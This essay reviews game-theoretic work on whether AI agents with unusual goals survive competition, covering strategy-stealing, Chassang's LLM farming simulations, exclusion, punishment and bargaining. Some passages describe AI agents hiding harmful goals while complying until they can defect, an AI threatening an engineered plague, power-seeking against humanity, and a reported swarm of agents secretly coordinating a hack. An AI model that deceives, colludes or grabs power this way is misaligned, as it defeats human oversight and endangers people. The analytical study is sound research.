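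The more profitable the forbidden means are, the more an agent loses by avoiding them. Agents that don't care whether the world survives have a similar advantage, since they can use productive but dangerous technologies. Christiano doubts that this matters much, because causing extinction on purpose seems much easier than causing it by accident. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk is more worried about vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space into a lower-energy state. If an agent with few resources could trigger it, only policing everywhere could prevent that agent from destroying everything.

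None of these exceptions always hurts the unusual agent. If most agents in a population keep their promises, the rare agent may be one that breaks them, and the majority can't copy it. When asked whether failures of strategy-stealing might hurt bad values as often as good ones, Carlsmith conceded that his argument is "a little cheat-sy", because he can search all possible values for ones that would beat his own, while real competition may never produce them. He also doubts that competitiveness is a single scale. A might beat B, B might beat C, and C might beat A, leaving no single winning strategy to copy.

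### Handing the goal to a delegate

Carlsmith separates labor from the values that direct it and from the things valued. If parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard's labor serves the parents' values, and the children are what the parents value. He expects human labor to be hopelessly uncompetitive once AI can do everything, but human values might still compete if capable AI systems worked for them. Similarly, an agent with an unusual goal needn't be good at competing if it can entrust its resources to an agent that is.

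It is hard to make the delegate pursue the right goal, and Christiano considers this the most important way that strategy-stealing could fail. If every smart AI ended up wanting paperclips, building one would help only those who wanted paperclips. Carlsmith mentions that training an AI to pursue goodness may be harder than training it to pursue clicks, because goodness may be harder to measure. But the same reasoning can favor rare goals. An AI can count paperclips, so a strange goal may be easier to delegate than a popular but vague one.

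An AI acting for a user also has to protect that user, whom rivals can kill or manipulate, because "do what this person wants" is a simple description of a goal only while the person is available. An AI that only wants paperclips could threaten to release an engineered plague, and humans might have no equivalent threat, although Christiano notes that machines depend on fragile infrastructure of their own.

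Wei Dai also objected that a delegate that defers to its user's current wishes will carry out the user's mistakes, and that a user can't copy a strategy that is too complicated to understand. Christiano answered that the instruction doesn't have to mention the strategy. The user could ask the AI to acquire flexible influence and make sure that the user stays in control of it. Training an AI to follow that instruction reliably is again the alignment problem, so his reply answers Dai's objection only if that problem can be solved.

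### Thinking first and staying the same

An agent that stops to work out what it wants can lose a race to one that doesn't. If an early lead is permanent, even a short delay may lose the race. Suppose Shulman's civilizations both travel at almost the speed of light, but the Eudaimonians spend five years debating before they launch. On the same assumptions as before, their share of the reachable universe falls from half to a quarter. If they debate for ten years, they are still at their home star when the Locusts arrive.

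Agents could, however, launch probes before they finish deliberating. Shulman mentions that a probe could carry an instruction to obey orders that travel behind the frontier, rather than the final goal, which would let its makers deliberate for millions of years. This doesn't help if they first need to decide whether launching is safe. The commenter on Carlsmith's talk worries about this because a race to launch could make it harder to put protections in place everywhere.

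A strategy of waiting also works only if the goal survives until the agent can pursue it. Christiano compares two 16th-century nobles. One has very specific wishes about the distant future but no clear way to act on them. The other thinks later generations will be wiser and should get what they want, so he has little to do except wait and prevent anything rash. Shulman expects digital goals to last much longer than a noble's, because computers can compare copies and correct errors. Error correction protects the text of the goal but not necessarily its influence on behavior, particularly if agents redesign their successors, as in Harris's model.

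Keeping a goal stable may also take resources, which Carlsmith observes that agents can save if they don't care what their successors want. He also describes a general pressure on agents to start valuing growth and power for their own sake. A lineage that expands like a locust for billions of years, intending to stop later, could lose its reason for stopping in that time.

### Why locusts can't be bargained with

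Carlsmith thinks people often confuse two ways competition can do harm. In a negative-sum dynamic, every party ends up worse off than in some available alternative. For example, two countries build huge arsenals when both would prefer to have small ones and spend the money on other things. In a failure of strategy-stealing, an agent loses because of what it values, even if the competition wastes nothing from its rival's point of view.

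The obvious solution to negative-sum dynamics is for the parties to agree to stop. Such an agreement may be hard to enforce, but everybody has a reason to want one, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology will help. For example, someone who wants happy people and someone who wants paperclips would both rather not burn galaxies for fuel, so they could agree to travel more slowly.

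An agent with locust-like values has no reason to agree to restraint. It wants growth and resource consumption for their own sake, so it loses nothing it cares about if it burns a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. It doesn't regard an arms race as a waste either, because it likes building weapons. Carlsmith compares offering it restraint to cooperating with a program that defects no matter what the other party does.

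Unlike Shulman's patient colonists, locusts also don't have to preserve a plan for later. Full locusts may be an extreme case, and one questioner pointed out that real agents are more likely to be half-locusts. Carlsmith replied that the same pressure would still act across the whole range. Others can presumably still bargain with a half-locust that also cares about something else, but such an agent has something to lose by racing.

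If bargaining fails, the remaining option is to stop such agents from arising or from growing too powerful, perhaps by limiting reproduction, military power or space settlement. Carlsmith finds this frightening, because whoever enforces the limits could become a tyrant or stop the world from changing. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, likewise says the mix of future personalities depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

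Carlsmith is less sure how bad a world of locusts would be. They would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and solve new problems. If consciousness comes with that kind of intelligence, their world would contain a lot of it. He still thinks unconstrained competition could plausibly be very bad, and that the best futures would require constraining it a good deal.

### Whether defense beats attack

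The commenter on Carlsmith's talk disputes how much locusts would destroy. If it's easier to defend a settled star system than to conquer it, agents with other goals can keep what they have and use it as they like. The commenter puts the chance that defense has the advantage in most respects at perhaps 80%, and concludes that leaving locusts completely unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's expected value. The commenter is in effect assuming that locusts take everything if attack has the advantage and almost nothing otherwise. Carlsmith says he often meets people who are confident that defense wins in space, and that their confidence surprises him.

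The odds are a rough guess by one commenter, who still wants serious precautions while the answer is uncertain. They also leave out the race to launch probes, which the commenter lists as a separate danger. Strong defenses protect the systems an agent has already settled, but not those that a faster rival reaches first.

The speed of light limits how much agents can gain in that race by wasting resources. A probe at 99% of the speed of light needs about three and a half times as much energy to reach 99.9%, and no amount of fuel can make it more than about 1% faster. If ordinary probes can get that close to the limit using few resources, rivals can match the locusts, and Shulman is probably right that most of the universe would remain for whatever they want to do with it. He would be wrong if large sacrifices kept producing useful gains in speed until late in the race, or if holding a system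 took so many resources that little remained for anything else. In that second case, an agent could never turn to its goal without losing its territory to one that hadn't.

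## When other agents refuse to trade with an agent that has a different goal

Unlike Shulman's colonists, who never need one another, an AI agent in an ordinary economy often depends on someone else's data, parts or labor to finish its product. Other agents can keep it from growing by refusing to trade with it, even if they are no better than it is at gathering resources.

### What a self-interested partner looks for

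Agents already have a reason to be choosy, since some partners offer more than others. *Biological Markets* (Noë and Hammerstein, 1994) shows how this choice acts as a selection pressure. In its imaginary example, a snake called the boa constructor builds a nest in the desert, and a shadowbird that lays its own eggs there shades both clutches with its tail. Two of the snake's eggs survive without a bird, four with a short-tailed bird and six with a long-tailed one. A bird with a nest would have six eggs, but growing a short tail reduces that by one and growing a long tail reduces it by three.

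If only one bird applies, the snake gains by accepting it whatever its tail length, so the bird grows a short tail and gets five eggs. If two birds apply, the snake can pick the one with the longer tail. Two short-tailed birds would get two eggs each on average, but either could get three for certain by growing a long tail. So both grow long tails, and their expected gain falls to zero.

In Noë and Hammerstein's general model, the result depends on how hard it is to compare partners. Selection favors generous offers if comparison is easy and the choosing side is scarce. If comparison is hard, there is also a stable outcome in which nobody is choosy and offers stay poor. AI agents can presumably compare many offers quickly, so they should face strong pressure to offer what their partners want.

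But this pressure acts on what an agent offers, so the agent's goal matters only if it affects the offer. An agent that spends its profits on useless canals loses no customers as long as its goods are as good and as cheap as anyone else's. In Chassang's farming game, a hops farm gets the same amount of beer whether the barley farm it trades with sends beer to humans or hoards it. A farm that only wants to grow should therefore trade with everybody. Farms will refuse to trade with hoarders only if their constitutions require it.

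### Rules that unravel from the top

Chassang models a constitution as a list of rules that a farm either has or lacks. The basic rule is to send a share s of the farm's beer to humans, and other rules restrict trade. A farm values a successful trade at one unit of beer but subtracts more than one unit for each of its trading rules that the partner breaches, so a single breach is enough to make it refuse.

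A population of simple altruists, which share and trade with anyone, has no protection against hoarders. A hoarder gets as many trades as the altruists do, but invests everything it makes instead of sharing.

Suppose instead that every farm is an enforcer, which shares half its beer and trades only with farms that share. A lone hoarder then finds no partners. But an altruist does as well as an enforcer when there are no hoarders to refuse, so the number of altruists can drift upward. When a few hoarders appear, altruists even have an advantage, because they make trades that enforcers turn down. Once altruists are more than half of the population, a lone hoarder outgrows everybody, because it keeps everything it makes in more than half of its matches, while the others keep half of what they make in all of theirs.

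Farms can add a second rule against trading with farms that are willing to trade with hoarders. This excludes the altruists, but farms can drop the new rule without losing any partners because nobody checks whether they have it. Chassang proves that no finite chain of such rules makes a sharing population evolutionarily stable, because a farm that drops the last rule always does at least as well as one that keeps it.

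### A rule that refers to itself

Every rule in the chain is enforced if the last rule also applies to itself. Chassang's norm enforcers share, refuse to trade with farms that don't share, and refuse to trade with farms that lack any of these three rules, including the last. They therefore exclude a farm that shares generously but trades with anyone, just as they exclude a hoarder.

Newcomers can then trade only with each other. If they make up a share ε of the population, each of them invests at most ε on average. A norm enforcer trades with the remaining 1 − ε and sends a share s of its beer to humans, so it invests (1 − s)(1 − ε). The norm enforcers grow faster as long as

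ε < (1 − s) / (2 − s)

When s is one half, they drive out any group of newcomers that makes up less than a third of the population. If the rule required no sharing, the limit would be one half, as in any contest between two equally productive types that refuse to trade with each other.

Chassang points out that sharing with humans is harder to protect than the norms in most theories of human cooperation. When members of a tribe help one another, the tribe gains and may outgrow tribes whose members don't. But beer sent to humans leaves the farms' economy, so a population that shares grows more slowly than one that hoards.

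### Why the rule fails under repeated mutation

The last result concerns a single invasion of a very large population. In a finite population where farms keep changing type, chance will eventually push the hoarders above a third of the population. Above that share, the norm enforcers may still find partners more often than the hoarders do, but they give away half of what they make, so the hoarders grow faster. Once the hoarders are a majority, the norm enforcers also have more trouble finding partners.

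To find out how often each type prevails, Chassang considers N farms, replaces one at a time, and makes mutations so rare that each new type dies out or takes over before the next one appears. If k of the farms are hoarders, the chance of losing a hoarder divided by the chance of gaining one is (1 − s)(N − k)/k. Combining these ratios as in the Moran process gives the fixation probabilities:

- A lone hoarder takes over a population of norm enforcers with probability 1/(2 − s)ᴺ⁻¹.
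- A lone norm enforcer takes over a population of hoarders with probability ((1 − s)/(2 − s))ᴺ⁻¹.

For ten farms and s = 1/2, these probabilities are about 1 in 38 and 1 in 19,683. If farms mutate in either direction equally often, the population consists entirely of norm enforcers about 0.2% of the time. In general, norm enforcers' long-run share is at most (1 − s)ᴺ⁻¹.

| Share sent to humans | Largest invasion repelled | Long-run share of norm enforcers, N = 10 | Long-run share, N = 100 |
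|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.7% | 47.7% | 27% |
| 10% | 47.4% | 27.9% | 0.003% |
| 25% | 42.9% | 7.0% | practically zero |
| 50% | 33.3% | 0.2% | practically zero |

A less demanding rule can therefore give humans more beer in the long run. With ten farms, they receive the most when the rule requires about an eighth of the beer: 2.9% of all the beer ever made, compared with 0.1% when it requires half.

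These long-run shares don't measure how long a norm lasts. Among 100 farms with an s of one half, a lone hoarder's chance of taking over is about 4 in 10¹⁸, so a population of norm enforcers that faced only occasional single mutations would keep the norm practically forever. The norm is in danger when mutation is so frequent that a third of the farms can lapse at about the same time. Assuming that mutation is equally likely in both directions also favors the norm because, as Chassang notes, there are many more ways to weaken or forget a principle than to rediscover it.

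Norm enforcers can't spread when they are rare because every refusal loses them a trade. Other forms of exclusion can leave the excluder better off. In *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* (2012), agents contribute to a common pot that multiplies what they put in, and some of them can shut out those who don't contribute. Suppose the pot triples contributions and a lone excluder is grouped with four agents who contribute nothing. The excluder puts in one unit, shuts out the other four and collects three units, for a gain of two. If it spends less than half a unit on shutting out each agent, it does better than the others, who get nothing, and its type can spread from a single agent. If it spends more, excluders need to be common before they can spread. Agents that run a shared server or database may also gain from exclusion, since each member they shut out leaves more for the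 rest.

### Sharing only when the norm is strong

Chassang's remedy is a pragmatic norm enforcer, which behaves like a hoarder while its type is rare. It trades with everyone until its type makes up at least half of the population, then refuses to trade with outsiders. It starts sharing once its type reaches a higher threshold, and gradually increases the amount it shares to s.

Pragmatic farms should start sharing only once they are common enough that sharing never puts them behind. If they make up a fraction p of the population and refuse to trade with outsiders, a pragmatic farm that shares fully invests (1 − s)p and a hoarder invests 1 − p. The pragmatic farm keeps up if p is at least 1/(2 − s), which is two thirds when s is one half. Chassang proves that if sharing starts no earlier than this threshold, and no earlier than the refusals, a population with rare and symmetric mutation consists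 entirely of pragmatic farms at least half of the time.

In one calculation by Chassang, a population of ten farms is entirely pragmatic about 99% of the time, compared with 0.2% for ordinary norm enforcers. The calculation assumes that refusals start at 50% of the population, and that sharing starts at 85% and reaches one half at 95%. A lone pragmatic farm then takes over a population of hoarders about 14% of the time, while a lone hoarder takes over a pragmatic population about 0.15% of the time. If losing the rules were a hundred times as likely as regaining them, the 99% would fall to about 49%.

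Humans get nothing from pragmatic farms while the farms' share of the population is below the threshold. A society that wanted to introduce them into a population of hoarders would have to wait for them to become a majority by chance, or install most of them at once.

### What happened with language models

To test these ideas, Chassang had OpenAI's model gpt-6-luna make all the decisions for 100 farms over 100 rounds, and ran the simulation ten times for each of four starting constitutions. The farms also have to learn which seeds to plant. Seeds come in five colors whose yields differ from farm to farm, plus a rotten kind that yields nothing. A farm can remember what it has learned only by writing it into its constitution.

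A constitution has room for ten principles of up to 50 words each, so a promise to humans takes up space that could hold a fact about seeds. After every round, each farm has a one in four chance that the model rewrites one of its ten slots from scratch, using only that farm's latest results. The model then revises every farm's whole constitution.

Each constitution tells the farm to avoid rotten seeds. Beyond that, they differ as follows:

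- **Altruist:** return at least half of the beer to humans.
- **Enforcer:** do the same, and reject partners that don't commit to returning at least 40%.
- **Norm enforcer:** also reject partners that don't choose their own partners by a rule like this one.
- **Pragmatic norm enforcer:** return half if the partner has committed to sharing and 30% otherwise. Apply all the trading restrictions if farms returned more than 40% of their beer on average in the last round. Below that, require only that the partner returns something.

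The alignment share in the table is the percentage of all the beer that went to humans.

| Starting constitution | Alignment share | Beer to humans | Total beer | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99.1% |
| Enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 91.8% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76.3% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 76.5% |

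Norm enforcers returned a larger share than enforcers, but they rejected so many trades that humans received almost the same amount of beer as they did from enforcers. The pragmatic farms rejected about as many trades as the norm enforcers but gave humans 25% more beer, a borderline statistically significant difference. If every farm had kept trading and sharing half, humans would have received about 8,500 units.

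Sharing declined in all four treatments. With the first three constitutions, only about 6% of the beer went to humans in the last 20 rounds. The pragmatic farms shared more throughout. The theorem doesn't apply to them, because they return 30% even when their partner hoards, and a farm that does this falls behind.

Selection may not explain most of the decline. In each round, the model has a 2.5% chance of rewriting a given principle from scratch. If losing the sharing principle always ended a farm's sharing and nothing else changed, rewriting alone would cut the alignment share from 50% to about 4% by round 100, with an average of about 18% over the 100 rounds. A run that rewrote principles but handed out new farms at random would show how much selection adds, but Chassang doesn't report one.

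The rate of rewriting is the same for all the constitutions, so it can't explain the differences between them. Trade refusals probably account for much of the difference, but the principles that remain after rewriting may also matter. An enforcer that loses its first principle still has one that mentions returning beer to humans, and the model may infer the goal from it. The constitutions that did better also mention humans more often.

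Chassang chose the high rates of rewriting and replacement, with 40 of the 100 farms closing each round, to reduce the computation the simulations needed. Slower rewriting would give the norm enforcers more time to drive out lapsed farms before others lapsed, so the simulation may underestimate how well the enforcers would do.

Ten runs per constitution with a smaller open model, Qwen3-8B, gave the same ranking, with alignment shares of 16.9%, 25.2%, 27.1% and 34.4%. Chassang also tried gpt-5-mini, with one run per constitution under each of two versions of the rewriting procedure. The pragmatic farms ranked first both times, with about 40%. The norm enforcers ranked above the enforcers in one version and below them in the other, which isn't surprising with single runs.

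### Protection for whatever is common

At the end of the gpt-6-luna runs, farms still rejected many trades, even though few farms shared much by then. Chassang takes this as a sign that the habit of refusing partners lasts longer than the sharing it was meant to protect.

Refusing to trade can protect a norm whether or not the norm is good. Suppose the common constitution told farms to paint their barns red and to refuse to trade with any farm that didn't do so or didn't insist that others do so. If paint is free, this norm can repel newcomers up to half of the population, whereas the norm of giving half to humans can repel them only up to a third. A norm of hoarding would be even harder to displace. If hoarders refused to trade with any farm that shared, sharers who gave away half would need to make up more than two thirds of the population before they grew faster than the hoarders.

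Exclusion therefore penalizes rare goals whether they are harmful or benign. It could keep a few hoarders out of a sharing population, but also the first agents with a better idea of what humans need. Developers who want agents to enforce a norm on each other would have to get the norm right at the start, or leave a way to change it that agents won't mistake for a breach.

Economists have found that agents can sustain such exclusion without caring about the norm. In the model in *Spontaneous Discrimination* (Pȩski and Szentes, 2012), every agent is black or white, wants only money, and can be both an employer and a worker. Employers meet workers at random, and hiring always brings an immediate profit. Before deciding, an employer sees the worker's color and a rough signal, called social color, of whom that worker has hired. A white employer that hires a black worker may acquire a black social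 color, and other white employers may then refuse to hire it when it needs work. It therefore turns down black workers unless the immediate profit exceeds what it expects to lose from missing future jobs.

An employer's social color can also change if they hire someone of their own color who has the wrong social color. This works like the self-referring rule in the farming game, because agents avoid both outsiders and those who associate with them. Employers who hire anyone don't make more money in this model, because they lose more from the boycott than they gain. This contradicts the common argument that competition should eliminate discrimination by rewarding such employers. In related work, Pȩski and Szentes show that under some conditions every stable outcome involves discrimination.

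In *Not Birds of a Feather* (2026), language model agents chose a collaborator from candidates that the researchers described as equally capable, but the candidates' stated personalities still strongly influenced the choice. Compared with evidence about people, the agents gave too much weight to whether a trait sounded suited to the task and too little to what a partner would be like to work with. An agent with a harmless goal that sounds wrong for the job might therefore lose partners even if no norm forbids the goal.

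### Partners that can't see the goal

The mechanism in Chassang's game depends on the farms being able to see each other's constitutions. In a simulated case study from *Why Are We Moral* (2025), language-model agents that form groups to hunt can likewise read labels stating each other's moral type. The cooperative agents exclude the two selfish ones, which both die without offspring. This is only one episode, and few real agents carry an honest label.

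Publishing a constitution doesn't solve the problem. Chassang gives the example of Anthropic's detailed constitution for its model Claude. Outsiders can read it, but they can't easily check that it governs every important decision, and a company might have to reveal trade secrets to prove it. He suggests that agents could judge partners by their observed choices instead. This would put pragmatic enforcers at a disadvantage, because while pragmatic enforcers are rare, nobody can tell them from hoarders by their behavior.

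*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) studies agents who keep changing partners, so a victim of cheating may never meet the cheater again. Cooperation can still survive because other agents punish the cheater. If every agent carries a label, such as a reputation or a license, and the community updates it systematically, the agents can sustain any outcome that benefits them all. The paper also gives an example in which agents cooperate knowing only what has happened to them. Any agent who meets a cheater starts cheating everyone, so a single breach eventually ends cooperation for all, including the agent that committed it.

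The threat of losing future trade deters agents who care about future profits, but not an agent whose goal makes it cheat regardless. *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) considers large populations in which agents can't identify their partners and some agents always cheat. If a rational agent started cheating constantly, the population would look as if it had one more of these cheaters. When the number of cheaters is uncertain enough, the other agents would hardly react. Constant cheating therefore can't earn much more than what rational agents already do, or they would switch to it. But a cheater always earns more than an honest partner in the same deal, so the gap in earnings can stay small only if rational agents nearly always cheat too.

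In a very large population, an average of 100 cheaters is enough to limit the difference in payoffs to about 0.04, on a scale from 0 (the worst possible payoff) to 1 (the best). So a few agents with a hidden and harmful goal may destroy the cooperation meant to exclude them. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *Sustaining Cooperation* accordingly associates exclusion with small groups, whose members can observe each other's behavior accurately.

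Labels would help AI agents only if the agents used them well, and the evidence that they do is mixed at best. *CoopEval* (2026), which compared ways of getting language models to cooperate, found that reputation worked much worse than repeated dealings with the same partner. Telling the models more about the background to a partner's past behavior made the results slightly worse. The models also cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the last round than with agents that had no history. These results are a bad sign for the self-referring rule, because a norm enforcer has to judge how its partner judges others. Chassang found that Qwen3-8B and gpt-5-mini struggled to interpret partners' constitutions, and gave the models summaries instead.

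Models can also be too lenient. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) studies reputation in groups and finds that under every stable cooperative norm, an agent helps if and only if everyone in the group has a good reputation. Current language models tend to forgive too much to apply this rule reliably, which would let exploiters persist.

An agent that hides its goal can also comply with the norm without changing the goal. Chassang's farms follow their constitutions mechanically, so the only way to remove a bad principle is to stop the farms that hold it from multiplying. An agent that plans ahead could share its beer and enforce the norm for as long as it needed partners, then pursue its own goal. Until then, the threat of exclusion would ensure that humans got the beer but put no selection pressure on the goal.

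### Agents that can do without the others

Refusing to trade with an agent puts no pressure on it if it doesn't need a trading partner. Chassang accepts that his mechanism fails if production becomes concentrated in a few integrated firms, since a firm that grows both crops can brew beer without trading. He doesn't think a market with only a few language model providers would cause the same problem, because many separate agents with different constitutions can run on one model. But agents that share a model might all misread their constitutions in the same way.

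The farming game also matches partners at random, so a rare type has almost nobody to trade with. Real agents can search for partners, and an agent that can copy itself might create them. If hoarders met each other in more than half of their matches, they would outgrow norm enforcers who give away half of their beer, no matter how few hoarders there were at the start.

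## When other agents punish, fight or pay off an agent with a different goal

An agent that needs no trading partners still needs computing power, energy and materials, and so do the agents around it. They can come into conflict over these resources even if none of them objects to another's goal. For example, an agent that digs canals and one that builds barns would conflict if both wanted the same field.

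### Why unrelated goals collide

AI safety researchers speak of instrumental convergence when agents with different goals want the same means, such as resources or staying in operation. Edouard Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, tried to measure how much conflict this creates. They put two simulated agents, one standing for a human and the other for a powerful AI, in a maze of 31 cells and gave them statistically unrelated goals. Their measure, POWER, is how well an agent can expect to do from a given starting point, averaged over many randomly drawn goals:

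POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

The state s describes where both agents stand. V(s) is the total reward the agent collects from s onward, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step, and R(s) is the part it gets immediately. The fraction turns the total into an average per step.

For each goal, the human agent learns its best behavior while the AI moves at random. The researchers then freeze the human's behavior and let the AI learn its best response. They correlate the two agents' power across all combinations of positions. A correlation of −1 would mean that whatever is good for one agent is bad for the other.

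| Planning horizon | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Long (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

When agents can't share a cell, a far-sighted AI has the most power where it can shut the human into a dead-end corridor, which makes the conflict worse. Short-sighted agents mostly lose options by standing next to each other, so both prefer to keep apart, which eases the conflict. In an earlier experiment on a grid of nine cells, unrelated goals gave a correlation of about −0.5. That correlation rose to zero only when the correlation between the goals was about 0.2.

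Part of this conflict comes from the way the experiments define a goal. Each goal gives a random value to every combination of the two agents' positions, so each agent cares where the other one is. If agents can share cells and each cares only about its own position, neither can affect the other, and the correlation is zero. The result therefore applies better to agents that care about the whole world than to agents that want a small part of it for themselves. The human agent also never adapts to the AI, so the experiments don't show what happens between equals.

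Even an agent that would benefit from more resources may not fight for them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates the claims that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and, the strongest of the three, that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He argues that the usual arguments and theorems don't establish the third claim.

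Thorstad also doubts that training will produce goals extreme enough to override such concerns. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumors to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because a model's answer to a hypothetical question may not match its behavior during a task. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Will Anderson describes how a swarm of OpenAI agents secretly coordinated to hack another company. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but adds that the claim may not predict much, since it isn't always clear which option would give an agent more power.

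### Punishment can protect any rule

Agents that stop working with a rule-breaker also lose something themselves, as the farms did when they turned down trades. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, a study of punishment in groups, points out that agents avoid this loss by directly punishing a free rider, an agent that benefits from the group's work without contributing.

In *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, Boyd and Richerson (1992) study what such punishment can sustain. Suppose each agent in a group of 20 must give up 5 units to follow a rule, and any agent can give up half a unit to take one unit from another. A lone rule-breaker keeps its 5 units but loses 19 if all the others punish it. Agents that don't punish rule-breakers are also punished, as under the norm enforcers' rule in the farming game, so an agent that declines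 to punish keeps half a unit but loses 18.

Boyd and Richerson call strategies like this moralistic and find that they can make any behavior that lowers an agent's payoff evolutionarily stable, whether or not it benefits the group. Being punished must lower an agent's payoff more than following the rule would, and more than punishing others would. *The Puzzle of Prosociality* (Gintis, 2001) likewise shows that norms can persist in a stable equilibrium even if they lower the payoffs of both the individual and the group. Punishment, like refusal to trade, therefore protects whatever behavior is already common.

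Punishment also becomes weaker as rule-breakers become more common. If nine of the 20 agents break the rule, each loses 11 units to the remaining followers. Each follower spends 9.5 units, 5 on the rule and 4.5 on punishing, so followers still do better. With eleven rule-breakers, each loses only 9 units while each follower spends 10.5, so rule-breakers do better. A group that can easily ruin one unusual agent may therefore be displaced by a dozen that arrive together.

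### Who pays for the punishing

Agents that leave punishment to others save half a unit per rule-breaker. If nobody punishes them for this, they gradually replace the punishers, much as altruists can replace Chassang's enforcers. Biologists call this the second-order free-rider problem.

If one agent's punishment makes the whole group behave better, that agent may gain more than it loses by punishing. But a second punisher loses just as much and improves the group's behavior only a little more. Henrich and Boyd (2001) cite the 1992 paper as showing that this kind of punishment may spread at first but can't exceed a modest frequency.

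Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003), in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, point out that the disadvantage of punishing shrinks as rule-breakers become rarer, while the disadvantage of following the rule stays the same. In the group of 20, breaking the rule saves 5 units however many others break it. Declining to punish saves 5 units when there are ten rule-breakers, half a unit when there is one, and nothing when there are none. Once rule-breakers are rare, selection against punishers is weak, so a modest opposing force, such as competition between groups, can keep punishers common. Without such a force, punishers can become less common by chance while there is nobody to punish.

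Location also affects which agents win. *Evolutionary Establishment of Moral and Double Moral Standards through Spatial Interactions* simulates agents on a grid that interact with their neighbors. Defectors, which contribute nothing, do best at first, but cooperators that don't punish then form clusters and overtake them. Later, defectors separate these clusters from clusters of cooperators that do punish. The defectors gain ground from the non-punishers but lose it to the punishers, which end up as a large majority. A few defectors thus help eliminate the non-punishers, which are second-order free riders. If a fine takes much more from the defector than imposing it takes from the punisher, the defectors die out early, and the two kinds of cooperator compete for a very long time. AI agents that mostly deal with a fixed set of neighbors might behave like this, but agents that can contact anyone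 probably wouldn't.

An operator could instruct its AI agents to report or block rule-breakers, and pay the computing costs itself. But this moves the problem to the operators, because an operator that leaves the policing to others can run its agents more cheaply.

The effect of punishment on an unusual goal depends on how the punished agent reacts. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* distinguishes punishment that lowers a free rider's fitness from punishment that makes it cooperate. An agent that keeps breaking the rule loses resources and its type becomes less common, while one that gives in gives up the same 5 units as everyone else and keeps its goal.

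### Fighting or settling

Suppose two agents both want the same 100 units of a resource. If they fight, the stronger one wins everything with probability 0.9, and each loses 10 units to the fighting. On average, the stronger agent ends up with 90 − 10 = 80 units and the weaker one with 10 − 10 = 0. Any split that gives the weaker agent between 0 and 20 units is therefore better for both than fighting. This range is 20 units wide because that is the total the two agents would lose by fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, uses this kind of reasoning to ask why states ever go to war, since a settlement would spare both sides the damage.

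Settling matters even more to an agent with an unusual goal than these averages suggest. A fight leaves it with nothing nine times out of ten, while settling for 10 units lets it survive with a tenth of the resources. A population that settles disputes can therefore keep many weak types that would soon disappear if its members fought.

The range shrinks if an agent doesn't mind fighting. If the stronger agent lost nothing by fighting, it would concede at most 10 units. If it had locust-like values and enjoyed the fight as much as an extra 10 units, it would concede nothing. *The Causes of War*, a university lecture, lists the costs of peace among the reasons why rational parties fight. In the example, if the two agents had to spend more than 20 units between them on guarding their shares, a fight that ended the rivalry would leave them better off in total.

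### What prevents a settlement

*Rationalist explanations for war* finds essentially two mechanisms that can stop rational parties from settling. One is private information that they have an incentive to misrepresent. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the weaker agent is secretly tough and would win 40% of the time. A tough agent expects 40 − 10 = 30 units from fighting, so it refuses any smaller offer. The stronger agent could avoid a fight by offering 30 units, which would leave it with 70. If it offers almost nothing, it keeps about 100 units when its rival is weak and gets 60 − 10 = 50 when its rival is tough and fights. The low offer leaves it with about 90 units on average, so it makes that offer, and the two agents fight 20% of the time.

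The tough agent can't avoid this by saying that it is tough, because a weak agent would say the same. It may be able to prove it, but doing so can destroy its advantage. For example, if it shows its rival an unpatched security hole in the rival's system, the rival can fix it.

The other mechanism is that a party may be unable to commit to keeping a deal. Suppose 100 units are at stake this year and another 100 next year, and a fight now would decide who gets both. The weaker agent is growing and will be an even match by next year. By fighting now, the stronger agent gets 180 − 10 = 170 units on average. If it waits, its rival can demand at least 50 − 10 = 40 units next year. Even if the stronger agent took all 100 units this year, it would have at most 160 over the two years, so it attacks.

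The weaker agent expects only 20 − 10 = 10 units from that fight, so it would willingly promise to take no more than 20 units next year, leaving its rival with 180. But once it has grown, it has no reason to keep the promise. Types that double quickly are most exposed to such an attack, so an unusual agent may be in the most danger when it is visibly spreading but still weak. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies the argument to states and claims that both mechanisms, especially commitment problems, add to the risk of a pre-emptive war.

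Some goals can't be partly satisfied. If each agent needs at least 95 of the 100 units to achieve anything, no split gives both of them enough. But a lottery that gives the weaker agent all 100 units with a probability between 0 and 0.2 is still better for both than fighting, for the same reason that the earlier splits were.

But the loser has to accept the result. The weaker agent expects 0 units from a fight, so it has no reason to fight if it loses the draw, but the stronger agent can expect 80 units from fighting and none from keeping its word. The lottery therefore fails unless something makes the stronger agent honor the result. This fits Powell's (2006) argument that indivisible stakes are a commitment problem rather than a separate cause of war.

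### Gains from wanting different things

So far both agents have wanted the same resource equally. Suppose instead that each has 50 units of land and 50 units of computing power. One agent wants forests and values a unit of land three times as much as a unit of computing power. The other wants mathematical proofs and has the opposite preference. By its own standards, each starts with 200 units of value. If the first agent trades all its computing power for all the second agent's land, each has 300. Two agents with identical goals would gain nothing from this trade.

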